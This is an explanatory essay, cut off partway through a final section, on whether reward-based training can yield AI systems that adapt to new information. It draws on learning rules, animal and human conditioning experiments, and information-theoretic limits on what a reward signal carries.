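# Can Reward-Based Training Produce AI Systems That Take In New Information?

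## How reward-based training works and what counts as taking in new information

Reward-based training, or reinforcement learning, is a family of methods for shaping the behaviour of an artificial system. The system acts and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. The method then adjusts the system so that behaviour followed by higher reward becomes more likely. Developers have used these methods to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots, and to turn language models into assistants that solve mathematical problems and write code. The idea comes from the study of animal conditioning, in which psychologists produce learning either by pairing one event with another (classical conditioning) or by rewarding and punishing what the animal does (operant conditioning).

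Training a neural network changes its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its policy. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Developers normally stop changing the weights once they release a system. A system might therefore take in new information in two ways, and it can be good at one but bad at the other. If training continues, it may absorb the information by changing the weights. The trained system may also respond to the information without any change to its weights.

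### From the law of effect to temporal-difference learning

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pressed a lever or pulled a loop. The cats scratched about until they made the right movement by accident, and over repeated trials they got out faster. He drew the law of effect from such experiments and set it out in a 1911 chapter, which the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces. Under this law, when satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes "more firmly connected with the situation" and more likely to recur there. Discomfort weakens the connection. Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect* quotes the full wording, which adds that greater satisfaction or discomfort changes the connection more. Thorndike thought that this law and one other explained all learning.

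The psychologist Eliot Hearst points out that, on this account, Thorndike's animals formed only bonds between a stimulus and a response and did not come to "expect" anything. The food strengthens the bond but is not part of it. If an experimenter later poisoned the food, that by itself would not change the bond, because the bond contains no record of what the response was for.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put expectation into the arithmetic in 1972, in a model of classical conditioning. For a single cue, such as a bell that comes before food, their rule amounts to

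V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is how much reward the cue predicts, r is the reward that arrives, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. The arrow means the quantity on the right replaces the old V. The difference r − V is the prediction error, and when it is zero, V stays the same. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as learning driven by surprise.

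Suppose a long run of rewarded trials has brought V to 1, α is 0.1, and the food then stops. Each trial now removes a tenth of what is left, so V goes to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656, 0.590 and 0.531, and falls below a half only on the seventh trial, at 0.478. A larger α would speed this up, but it would also make V react more to chance misses. If food follows a cue four times in five and V is 0.8, one miss lowers V to 0.72 when α is 0.1, but to 0.4 when α is 0.5. A single missing reward looks the same whether the world has changed or the animal was unlucky, so learning slowly is partly a way to avoid overreacting to bad luck.

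Temporal-difference learning extends the rule to situations that follow one another, where the reward may come many steps after the choice that earned it:

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α[r_{t+1} + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]

Here s_t is the state, or situation, at time t, and V(s_t) is the total reward that the learner predicts from there on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The prediction error now compares the old prediction with the reward just received plus the prediction at the next state, so value spreads backwards from the state where the reward arrives to the states that lead to it. If the learner instead stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, it can choose the action with the highest value. Such methods are called model-free because they store how good each action has proved, without a model of what the action leads to.

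### Policy gradients and groups of attempts

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Write θ for the weights and π_θ(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. For a single decision, the basic update is

θ ← θ + η(r − b)∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

The term beginning with ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly raises the log-probability of the action just taken, and η sets the size of the step. The baseline b is usually an estimate of the average reward in that state. The update makes the action more likely if its reward r is above b and less likely if r is below b. The difference r − b estimates the action's advantage, which Guidi and colleagues write as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better the action is than average. This is close to Thorndike's law in modern notation, except that "satisfaction" now means doing better than usual.

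Developers apply the same idea to language models, starting with a base model that has learned from large amounts of text but has had no reward-based training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the model generates responses to a prompt, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and the training step shifts the weights towards the responses that scored higher. A penalty keeps the model from drifting far from where it started. For a mathematics problem, the reward is typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a whole generated solution as one trajectory, a sequence of actions that becomes more probable if it solves the task.

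A common way to get the baseline is to have the model attempt the same problem several times and compare the attempts with one another. Such a set of attempts is a group, and the advantage of attempt i is its own reward minus the group's mean:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G)/G

where G is the number of attempts. Suppose G is 8 and two attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the update favours whatever the two successes did. Now suppose that all eight fail. The mean is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. If all eight succeed, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. Either way the update multiplies its direction by zero and the rewards teach the model nothing. Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards in the group, which changes the size of the steps in mixed groups but cannot make a signal out of equal rewards.

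The group method can therefore fail to respond when the correct answer to a question changes. Suppose a model always gives the same answer, and the correct answer changes overnight. Yesterday's group of eight attempts earned eight 1s, and today's earns eight 0s. A learner following the Rescorla-Wagner rule with V at 1 would register the largest error it could. The group method registers none because it compares today's attempts only with each other. If one attempt happens to give the new answer, it gets an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125. If the model gives the new answer one time in a hundred, about 8% of groups of eight will contain such an attempt. If it never gives the new answer, training can continue indefinitely without effect.

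Clay and colleagues saw this happen in a deliberately simple task, where the model earned its reward only by producing one particular film quotation. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it, while a smaller model with about a 0.5% chance never learned it. They attribute the failure specifically to all-or-nothing rewards. They report that training can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows if the reward gives accurate partial credit for getting closer.

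### Kinds of new information and routes of change

"New information" covers several things that require different abilities, which a small example can help distinguish. An agent stands at a junction where the left passage leads to a room that has always held a reward of 1, and the right passage leads to a room with a reward of 0.6. After long training, the agent goes left every time, but then someone removes the reward from the left room.

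The agent may find this out by going left and getting nothing. It then experiences the changed payoff itself, for the action it needs to revise, and the law of effect and the learning rules derived from it handle this case most naturally. If the rule credits the outcome directly to the choice and α is 0.1, the stored value of "left" drops below 0.6 after five empty trips, to 0.59.

The agent may also learn something in one place that should change its behaviour in another. Suppose that someone carries it straight into the left room seven times, and the room is empty each time. A temporal-difference learner lowers its value for the room to 0.478. Its value for turning left at the junction stays at 1, because it has not been at the junction and so has had no prediction error there. When it is put back at the junction, it still goes left. With γ at 1, it must walk to the empty room nine more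 times before its value for turning left drops below 0.6. Psychologists have long tested whether animals can connect separate experiences in this way, using outcome devaluation (making a reward worthless away from the task) and latent learning (letting the animal explore a maze before it contains a reward).

The third possibility is that somebody tells the agent, through a sign at the junction that reads "left room empty". The agent has not experienced anything that a reward could reflect. The sign will change its behaviour only if it can connect the words to the choice and has some reason to act on them.

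Behaviour can change by three routes. One is further updates to the weights, which all the rules above describe. This requires the training process to be running and rewards that differ from what the method compares them with.

Planning is another way to use new information. A model-based learner stores what its actions lead to and uses that record to work out which action is best now. If it has recorded that the left passage leads to the left room, and that the left room is empty, it can turn right on its next visit to the junction without first making a wasted trip. Guidi and colleagues similarly distinguish habitual control in people, which can persist after its outcome has become undesirable, from goal-directed control, which depends on the outcome still being wanted. Planning may still require weight updates. If the model of the world is a neural network, it has to be trained on the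 new information about the room, but one correction to the model can change many decisions.

The remaining route is in-context adaptation, a change of behaviour caused by what the system has just seen or been told, with its weights unchanged. Whether a policy can adapt this way depends heavily on what it receives as input. *Policy Gradient With Serial Markov Chain Reasoning*, a 2022 paper, observes that reinforcement-learning policies have traditionally mapped the current state straight to action probabilities, making each decision "from scratch". If the state contains only the view of the junction, such a policy must behave identically before and after a visit to the empty room. A language model's state, as Clay and colleagues define it, is the whole text so far, so a correction made three paragraphs earlier is part of the input to every word that follows. This makes in-context adaptation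 possible, but leaves open whether training with reward strengthens it, weakens it or leaves it unchanged.

### The dispute over whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), four researchers at the AI company DeepMind, make the boldest case for reward in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. They also conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error to maximise reward will, in rich enough environments, come to show general intelligence in practice.

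"Reward is Enough" argues that an agent in a rich world must keep learning because such a world contains more facts than any agent could carry from birth. An early human might have been born among polar bears or among lions, and might later have gone blind or met with locusts or war. High reward in such a world requires the ability "to fully and continually adapt its behaviour to new experiences", and the paper holds that any ability repeatedly needed in an environment must eventually appear in the behaviour of an agent that keeps improving its reward. It applies this to language too, since an agent that understands a warning of danger can predict a negative reward and avoid it. The agent acts on its whole history of observations and actions, and it may learn by adjusting parameters or by building a model and planning with it. The paper offers no guarantee about how much experience the agent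 would need, and it accepts that one can construct environments where learning fails. The agent it describes also never stops learning, unlike a language model released with fixed weights.

Among later papers on the same side, *What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (2023) asks which algorithm and which reward would be enough, and how an agent could generalise quickly to new tasks. It looks to animal learning for answers. The position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* argues for using reward earlier in training, on the grounds that language models struggled with simple programming problems when these were set in unfamiliar programming languages.

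In *Reward is not enough*, the financial AI researcher Vacslav Glukhov (2022) argues that most of the impressive demonstrations of reinforcement learning reproduce "reflexive behaviours or fixed action patterns". His example is a bee struggling against a window pane. Flying towards the light usually works, but the bee keeps doing it even when it doesn't. Glukhov considers agents trained by standard reinforcement-learning algorithms reflexive in this sense, whereas an intelligent agent can imagine and choose a course of action that no training data represents. He grants that new observations can modify reflexes, but argues that a reflexive agent generally cannot work out for itself how to weigh the benefit of new knowledge against what it takes to acquire it. He calls an agent unsafe if it cannot recognise that its surroundings differ substantially from those it was trained for.

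Part of the dispute is over whether reinforcement learning is a form of behaviourism, the school that explained behaviour by past reward and punishment. Silver and colleagues distinguish the two because their agent can build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists never ruled out internal states, and that Silver and colleagues' programme is a narrower version of behaviourism.

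A blog post with nearly the same title, *Reward Is Not Enough*, objects that reward is the wrong signal for training beliefs. In its example, a camper named Ned has an unpleasant encounter with a spider in the outback. If the negative reward trained every part of his brain, he would become less keen on camping there, which is useful, but also less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound or to recognise a spider when he saw one. The post concludes that this is why brains do a great deal of processing that the main reward signal does not train.

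Park, Islam and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* that "reinforcement learning" has come to cover two different processes, evolution and operant conditioning, and that current methods, especially model-free ones, resemble evolution. One reason they give is that training takes an enormous amount of experience, sometimes more than 200 years of play, as with a program that learned the video game StarCraft II, while a rodent in a conditioning box learns within a few trials when to pull a lever. The other is that the resulting policy is brittle. They cite earlier work in which a policy trained on the Atari game Breakout became ineffective when the paddle was moved a few pixels. They propose training an agent in a simulated world, adding an unfamiliar lever and light, and crediting the agent with operant conditioning only if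 it learns what to do in a few trials, "say less than ten".

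## What experiments on animals and people show

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists explained how rats learn a maze much as Thorndike would have. They thought that reaching the food strengthened the links between the sights along the route and the turns the rat had just made. According to the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a favourite comparison was a telephone switchboard that connected incoming signals to outgoing movements. The American psychologist Edward Tolman disagreed, arguing that rats learn something closer to a map, and that they can learn it before they have any reason to use it.

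### Learning a maze before it holds food

Hugh Blodgett published an early test of this kind in 1929. He ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with six choice points, once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, another from the third, and another from the seventh. Until they found food in the maze, the two groups that started without it ate only later, in their home cages. Tolman reported in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948) that these rats' errors hardly fell while the maze held no food, then dropped steeply on the days right after their first meal there.

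Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a larger version in 1930, with 14 choice points and a longer wait. One group always found food, another never did, and a third first found it on day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows the third group doing as well on day 12 as the group that had found food every day. According to Ormrod's textbook (2008), the third group then overtook the others. Tolman concluded that animals can learn without reward, but that reward affects whether they show what they have learned.

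Learning rules that rely on reward do not easily explain the size of the jump. Under simple temporal-difference learning, the first meal raises only the value of the last choice before the food. The second meal also raises the value of the choice before that, and each later meal reaches one choice further back. In a maze with 14 choices, the first turn gets no credit until the fourteenth rewarded run, which takes two weeks at one run a day. Some versions of the rule work faster by crediting every choice on a run at once, but they also strengthen any wrong turns the rat took on the way to its first meal. Tolman and Honzik's rats gave up most of their wrong turns by the next day, which is hard to explain unless they already knew where the alleys led.

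One objection is that the unfed rats did receive some reward. Ormrod notes that even the rats that never found food improved somewhat, so something about the maze may have rewarded them, perhaps the chance to explore or being lifted out at the end. A small reward of this kind could explain slow improvement over the first ten days, but it doesn't easily explain the sudden change on day 12.

### Making the reward worthless

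If Thorndike's account is right, giving a rat an aversion to a food should not by itself stop the rat from working for it. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this at Cambridge in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The experimenters then used injections of lithium chloride to make some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for and others ill after eating the free pellets, until the rats refused the kind that had been paired with illness. When the rats returned to the lever, those that refused the pellets they had worked for pressed less than those that refused the free ones. Both groups had been made ill in the same way, but they differed in whether the lever had produced the pellet they now refused, so the rats must have learned which pellet the lever produced.

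The experimenters withhold all food during the final test to prevent further learning, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. If pellets still arrived, a rat could learn by pressing the lever that it now brought something nasty, and the law of effect would be enough to make it press less. Without pellets, a rat that presses less has combined two separate experiences, pressing for the pellet and falling ill after eating it.

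In 1982 Adams reported that the ability can fade with practice. He let some rats earn 100 pellets and others 500, then made the pellets worthless. The rats that had earned 100 pressed less, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats whose pellets were still good to eat. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes this contrast as a seminal finding for telling habits from goal-directed behaviour, and modellers have since used it as a test for theories of habit.

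Dickinson proposed an explanation in a 1985 paper on what he called behavioural autonomy. Early in training, a rat presses at an uneven rate and gets food more often when it presses more, so it experiences the connection between pressing and food. A practised rat presses at a high rate that hardly varies, so it no longer experiences that connection, and its surroundings come to control the action. The same reasoning applies to the schedule of rewards. On a ratio schedule, every press has some chance of producing food, so pressing faster earns more. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster earns little extra. De Wit and colleagues cite animal research in which interval schedules did make rats less sensitive to devaluation than ratio schedules.

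The effect of training is less regular than Adams's two groups suggest. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats on an interval schedule that failed the devaluation test after two sessions and after eight, and passed it only after 16. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule. Even after at least 100 sessions, they pressed the alcohol lever less if they had drunk alcohol beforehand than if they had drunk sucrose. As training went on, some rats became less sensitive to devaluation and others became more sensitive. The number of rewards alone evidently doesn't determine whether an action becomes a habit.

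### Stored values and planning

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained the shift by proposing that the brain contains both a model-free and a model-based learner. An example with a single lever shows how the two differ. If a press produces a pellet four times in five and a pellet is worth 1 to the rat, the stored value of pressing settles near 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 after training, while doing nothing is worth 0. Poisoning then changes a pellet's value from 1 to −1. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* uses the same two pellet values in its simulations.

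The model-free learner stores one number for the lever, 0.8. Nothing that happened in the home cage changed that number, so the learner still presses. The model-based learner stores the chance of a pellet, 0.8, and the value of a pellet, which is now −1. It recalculates the lever's value as 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8, so it does not press the lever at all.

If the lever kept delivering poisoned pellets, the model-free learner would eventually give pressing it a negative value. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an average result of −0.8 for each press, the stored value would fall from 0.8 to 0.64, 0.496 and 0.366, and drop below zero on the seventh press. In the real test, however, the lever delivers nothing. The value then shrinks towards zero at the same pace whether or not the food has been spoiled, so poisoned and healthy rats would behave the same if they were purely model-free learners. Adams's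 rats with 500 rewards behaved this way.

Daw, Niv and Dayan also proposed a rule for which learner controls the action: the one whose values are estimated to be less uncertain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but calculating through several steps introduces errors that more experience doesn't remove. Stored values are poor at first but become reliable with practice, provided the world stays the same. Control should therefore pass from planning to stored values over training.

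The theory also accounts for two exceptions. Rats that work on two levers for two different foods tend to stay sensitive to devaluation. According to the theory, this is because the harder task leaves the stored values uncertain for longer. Rats' visits to the food tray can also stay sensitive to devaluation after lever-pressing has become a habit, because the tray is only one step from the food, so the calculation is short.

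On this view, an overtrained rat that ignores the poisoning is relying on a long period of stability that has ended. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off between relying on stored values and using a model of the world to simulate the future. Looking up a stored value is much quicker. But stored values depend on everything that follows an action, so when a route closes or a goal loses its worth, many of them become wrong together, and the learner has to correct each one by experience. A model normally needs correcting only where the world has changed.

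Other theories reach a similar division without two separately designed learners. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained an artificial agent with two networks that had the same structure and received the same inputs. They maximised

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

Here E[R] is the expected reward under π, the policy the agent acts on, and π₀ is a default policy. L(π₀) measures how complicated the default is, L(π|π₀) measures how far π departs from it, and λ sets how much both count against the reward. The agent learned to go to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one goal more often than the other. The default network learned to ignore the cue. When the researchers disabled the other network, the agent headed for the more frequent goal whatever the cue was. A single training objective had produced both a flexible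 part and a habitual part, but the habit depended on the complexity penalty the researchers had added to the reward.

### Predicting where actions lead

Between a single stored value and a full model lies the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. The learner stores, for each state, how often it expects to visit every other state from there, with later visits counting for less. It stores the reward in each state separately. The value of a state is then

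V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

or V = M·R for short, where M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after starting in s, R(s′) is the reward there, and the sum runs over all states. Carvalho and colleagues show how M relates to a model. If T is the table of one-step moves under the current policy, then M = T + γT² + γ²T³ + …, which adds up where the learner will be after one step, two steps, three steps and so on. The total is quick to use, but it no longer contains the individual moves.

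At the junction in the earlier example, a temporal-difference learner kept turning left even after seven visits to the emptied left room. A learner with a successor representation would have M = 1 for "turning left leads to the left room" and would use the same seven visits to lower its estimate of the room's reward, R, to 0.478. It would then value the left turn at 1 × 0.478 = 0.478, which is less than the 0.6 for the right turn, so it would turn right at the next opportunity.

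The agent copes less well when the rewards stay the same and the passages change. Suppose a builder reroutes a corridor beyond the junction, and the agent discovers this only in the corridor. It corrects its predictions for the corridor, but its predictions from the junction still add up visits along the old route. Those predictions change only after it travels from the junction again or replays the journey in some way. A model-based learner would get the right answer by following the corrected moves one after another.

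Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested this prediction on people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). Participants first learned two short chains of states that ended in different rewards. Then they relearned the later part of each chain without going back to the beginning. In one condition, the rewards had swapped places. In the other, the rewards stayed in place, but the middle states now led to the opposite ends. Finally, they judged which starting state was better.

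Suppose that the first chain ends in 10 points and the second in 1. Either change makes the second start worth 10 and the first worth 1, so the right answer is the same in both conditions. The three kinds of learner reach different answers:

| Learner | Rewards change places | Paths cross over |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values only | Still prefers the first start | Still prefers the first start |
| Successor representation | Switches to the second start | Still prefers the first start |
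| Full model | Switches to the second start | Switches to the second start |

People revised their preferences more fully after a change in rewards than after a change in paths, as the successor representation predicts. They still revised somewhat after the paths crossed over, which a learner using only a successor representation can't do. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine the successor representation with some model-based calculation. The experiment is a reason to test a system on more than one kind of change, because a learner that adapts to new rewards can still fail when the same rewards lie along different paths.

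### The two-step task

In 2011, Daw and colleagues devised a task that separates choices based on stored values from choices based on planning on every trial. A participant first chooses between two pictures. Picture A leads to screen X 70% of the time and to screen Y 30% of the time. The percentages are reversed for picture B. On the second screen, the participant chooses between two more pictures and either wins money or doesn't. The chances of winning change slowly throughout the task, so the participant always has something new to learn.

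The informative trials are those where an unusual transition ends in a win. Suppose a participant picks A, lands on Y, which follows A only 30% of the time, and wins. A learner that credits the reward to the action that preceded it will pick A again. A planner will raise its estimate of Y and switch to B, which leads to Y more often. If both screens were worth 0.5 and the win raises Y to 0.6, the planner values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

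Daw and colleagues had 17 people complete 201 trials each and found signs of both stored values and planning in their choices. A win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected from stored values, but the effect was weaker after an unusual transition, as expected from planning. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had linked to model-free prediction errors, also reflected predictions that required a model of the task.

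Later work made it harder to infer from people's choices how they had computed them. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015 that a learner can imitate planning using only stored values. After enough trials, it could learn a fixed response from reward, such as "after a win on Y, pick B". Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people behaved almost entirely like planners when the instructions included a story that made sense of the unusual transitions. Some of the apparent model-free behaviour may therefore have come from people who had misunderstood the task and were planning with the wrong model.

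### Whether practice makes people inflexible

If stored values take over with practice, overtrained people should fail the devaluation test as Adams's rats did. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported this result in 2009. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days they kept pressing for it. The study had 31 participants, and as of 2018 it was the only one to have shown this effect of long training in people.

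De Wit and colleagues then published five failed attempts to produce it. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to the left or right wrist, after either two or 33 training trials with each warning signal. The experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students that wrist was now safe. Responses to its signal dropped by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and the longer training made no reliable difference. In a version with unpleasant noises, the group with the most training (96 trials per signal) adjusted no less than the group with the least (four).

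Another 43 people earned coins worth points by responding to pictures. They responded 160 times to some pictures and 32 times to others, then learned that a market crash had made certain coins costly to collect. The amount of practice again had no detectable effect, even though they had only a second to respond during the test.

The last two experiments, one in New York and one in Amsterdam, followed Tricomi's procedure as closely as possible. In New York, participants with one day of training made an average of 1,897 key presses, and those with three days made 8,642. Both groups pressed less for the snack they had eaten their fill of, to about the same degree, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect of training over an effect by about four to one. This is moderate evidence, and it doesn't rule out an effect from months of practice, but it makes it doubtful that three days of key-pressing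 reliably produce Tricomi's result.

Two more teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, repeated the snack experiment and also found no effect of training length, but they drew the opposite conclusion from de Wit and colleagues. When they sorted participants by how much their pressing had changed, most people in both groups showed almost no change. They suggested that one day of the task is already enough to create a habit, so the other two days would add nothing.

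Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Someone who is full of crisps may still press for crisps because they want to take some home, want to do well in the experiment, or are bored. The experimenter then mistakes goal-directed behaviour for a habit. The researchers replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds that stood for money. After training, they told participants that collecting gold would now reduce their earnings. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 71 fell into a group that clearly adjusted, and most of the other 36 adjusted a little. Longer training went with more flexibility. The group that clearly adjusted included 40 of the 52 people who trained for three days and 31 of the 55 who trained for one.

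People who still rated the gold as attractive after the announcement changed their behaviour less, and the researchers found the same relation when they reanalysed the data from Pool and Gera. The correlations were modest, at 0.32 in the new data and 0.20 and 0.28 in the old, so failed devaluation explains some of the persistence but leaves much of it unexplained. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had also predicted a single flexible group but found two. Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one day of training had already made nearly everyone habitual.

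People do still have habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments by Robert Hardwick and others in which participants who had to respond almost at once fell back on practised responses they no longer wanted. The same people responded correctly when they had a little longer to prepare. The old response had survived, but people usually had time to override it. In studies of obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients often keep responding for outcomes that have lost their value. De Wit and colleagues note that either unusually strong habits or unusually weak planning could cause this, and they think the evidence favours weak planning.

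These experiments also differ from the rat studies in that participants were told what had changed and didn't have to lose money first. De Wit's students heard that a wrist was safe, and the participants in the gold experiment read a sentence on a screen. People can connect a statement with an action they learned through reward, and most do so at once. The rats had to fall ill to learn that the pellets were bad, although they could then apply this to the lever without pressing it again.

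### Practice on problems that keep changing

The devaluation studies all give the learner one problem and repeat it. In *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949), Harry Harlow instead gave monkeys a series of problems. In each one, he showed them two different objects, always hid food under the same one, and swapped their positions at random. After some trials, he started again with two new objects. Eight monkeys worked through 344 such problems.

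On the early problems, the monkeys improved slowly over many trials. By the end, they chose correctly about 97% of the time on the second trial of a problem with new objects. Their first choice was a guess, so about half the time they found no food. A score of 97% therefore means that they learned nearly as much from finding nothing as from finding food. If they found food, they stayed with that object, and if they didn't, they switched to the other.

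Harlow then added reversals. After a monkey had settled on the right object, he moved the food to the other one without warning. The monkeys learned the first few reversals slowly, but with practice they switched after a single miss. A learner that gradually adjusts a stored value for each object would keep choosing the old one for several trials, and for longer if that object had been rewarded more often. The monkeys had learned a rule for using rewards as evidence. The rule didn't depend on any particular object, so it still worked when the objects changed.

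Reward had trained this rule too, since the monkeys worked for food throughout. After several hundred problems with different answers, Harlow's monkeys could respond to a change within one trial. Adams's rats, which had been rewarded five hundred times for pressing the same lever, did not respond to a change in the food. The animals and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a learner has no reason to watch for change when the problem stays the same, whereas a monkey that didn't watch for it in Harlow's series would have lost food on every new problem.

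### What animals know before the experiment starts

Robert Rescorla's 1988 article *Pavlovian Conditioning: It's Not What You Think It Is* argues that psychologists outside his field still misunderstand conditioning. In his account, animals learn which events predict others, rather than linking any two events that happen to occur together. In one of his main examples, some rats receive electric shocks only during a tone. Others receive just as many shocks during the tone, but also receive shocks at the same rate when it is off. Only the first group comes to fear the tone, because the tone predicts shocks only for that group.

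Rescorla concluded that an animal in a conditioning experiment resembles "an information seeker" that learns how events in its world are related. The tone experiment doesn't require that explanation, since his own model with Wagner can explain the result by treating the tone and the rest of the cage as competing predictors of the shock. Devaluation and latent learning support his view more strongly, because in both the animal uses something it learned in one situation to decide what to do in another.

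He also said that animals bring preconceptions to the task. John Garcia and Robert Koelling had shown this in 1966 using thirsty rats that drank flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. They made some of the rats ill later and gave others a shock to the feet. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour and paid little attention to the light and noise, while the rats that had been shocked did the reverse. The flavour had accompanied the punishment as consistently as the light and noise had, so the difference came from the rats, which connect taste with sickness far more readily than with pain.

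The devaluation experiments depend on this readiness. A rat needs only a few bouts of illness to develop an aversion to a pellet, and it associates the illness with the pellet rather than with the cage, the lever or the experimenter's hands. Tolman's rats likewise had brains that evolution had shaped for navigation, and they had spent their lives finding their way around before anyone put them in a maze. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour depends more on wiring specified by the genome than on learning, citing the colt that walks within hours of birth.

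Rewarding an action doesn't determine what the learner acquires. Rats rewarded with the same pellets can learn what pressing a lever produces, or form a habit of pressing it regardless of the result. A monkey given a series of food rewards can learn a general rule for solving new problems. These findings count against any argument that training by reward can only produce reflexes. They are much weaker evidence that an artificial network trained in the same way will be flexible, because a network that starts from random weights has no prior disposition to associate illness with food or to remember where an empty corridor leads.

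## What mathematical results say about learning from reward

Mathematical results can help separate what reward contributes to learning from what the learner brings to the task. Some establish limits on what reward-based training can add to a system's weights. Others concern what a capable agent must have learned, and how reward can train a policy to respond to new evidence without further changes to its weights.

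### How much information a reward can carry

Suppose that a model has to produce a four-digit code it doesn't know, and that its only feedback is a reward of 1 for the right code and 0 for anything else. If it succeeds with probability p, the entropy of the reward, meaning the average amount of information in it, is

H(R) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when success and failure are equally likely. It falls towards 0 when either outcome is nearly certain, because the reward then tells the learner little it could not have predicted.

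In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) use this quantity to argue that k attempts at a prompt provide at most k·H(R) bits of useful information. The model generates the attempts itself, so without the rewards they contain no information about which answer is right. The argument is informal and not a proven theorem, but it rests on the standard facts that a signal cannot convey more information on average than its entropy, and that k signals cannot convey more than the sum of their entropies.

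A model that guesses codes at random succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so p is 0.0001 and each attempt yields about 0.0015 bits. Nearly all of this information comes from the rare successes. A success reveals the whole code, which provides log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, while a failure rules out one code and provides about 0.00014 bits. A sentence that states the code provides all 13.3 bits, as much as about 9,000 random guesses provide on average.

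Group-based training provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. With eight attempts per group, only about one group in 1,250 would contain the right code.

The limit matters much less when there are few possible answers. Harlow's monkeys needed only one bit to choose between two objects, and a single failure could supply it. But someone guessing a code learns almost nothing from one wrong guess about what to try next.

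The bound also assumes that the reward is the only feedback the model gets. But an agent that opens a door sees what is behind it, and a program that crashes may print an error message. These observations can carry far more information than the reward, although a policy-gradient update does not directly train the model to remember them.

A small amount of information can still change behaviour greatly if the model already has the ability it needs. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7.6 billion weights, on school mathematics problems, adjusting only 13 numbers. Reward-based training raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised it to 83%. The untrained model scored 88% in another of their comparisons, which used a different set-up, so the size of the gain depends on how it is measured.

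The 13 numbers took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is enough to store about 15 four-digit codes. An update that small can hold little new mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability it later showed. The result is good evidence that reward can bring out existing skills with a very small update, but not that it can supply facts the model lacks.

Longer tasks make the shortage of information worse. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, point out that a single reward at the end carries the same limited amount of information however many steps the task takes. They have the model write a short reflection on its finished attempt, then train it towards the word choices it would have made with the reflection in view. This gives a training signal for every word in the response, so they describe the supervision as growing in proportion to the response's length.

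That gives the model more guidance about how to use the available information, but not necessarily more information about the world. The same model writes the reflection and grades the words. If the only feedback from the environment was that the attempt failed, the reflection can draw only on that feedback and on what the model had already learned. That could be enough to identify an arithmetic mistake, but not to discover an unknown code.

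### Why the starting model matters

The code example assumes the model is equally likely to guess any answer. A language model starts reward training with strong expectations from the text it was trained on, and these determine how long it takes to find a rewarded answer. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) worked out how this time depends on those expectations for a simplified language model.

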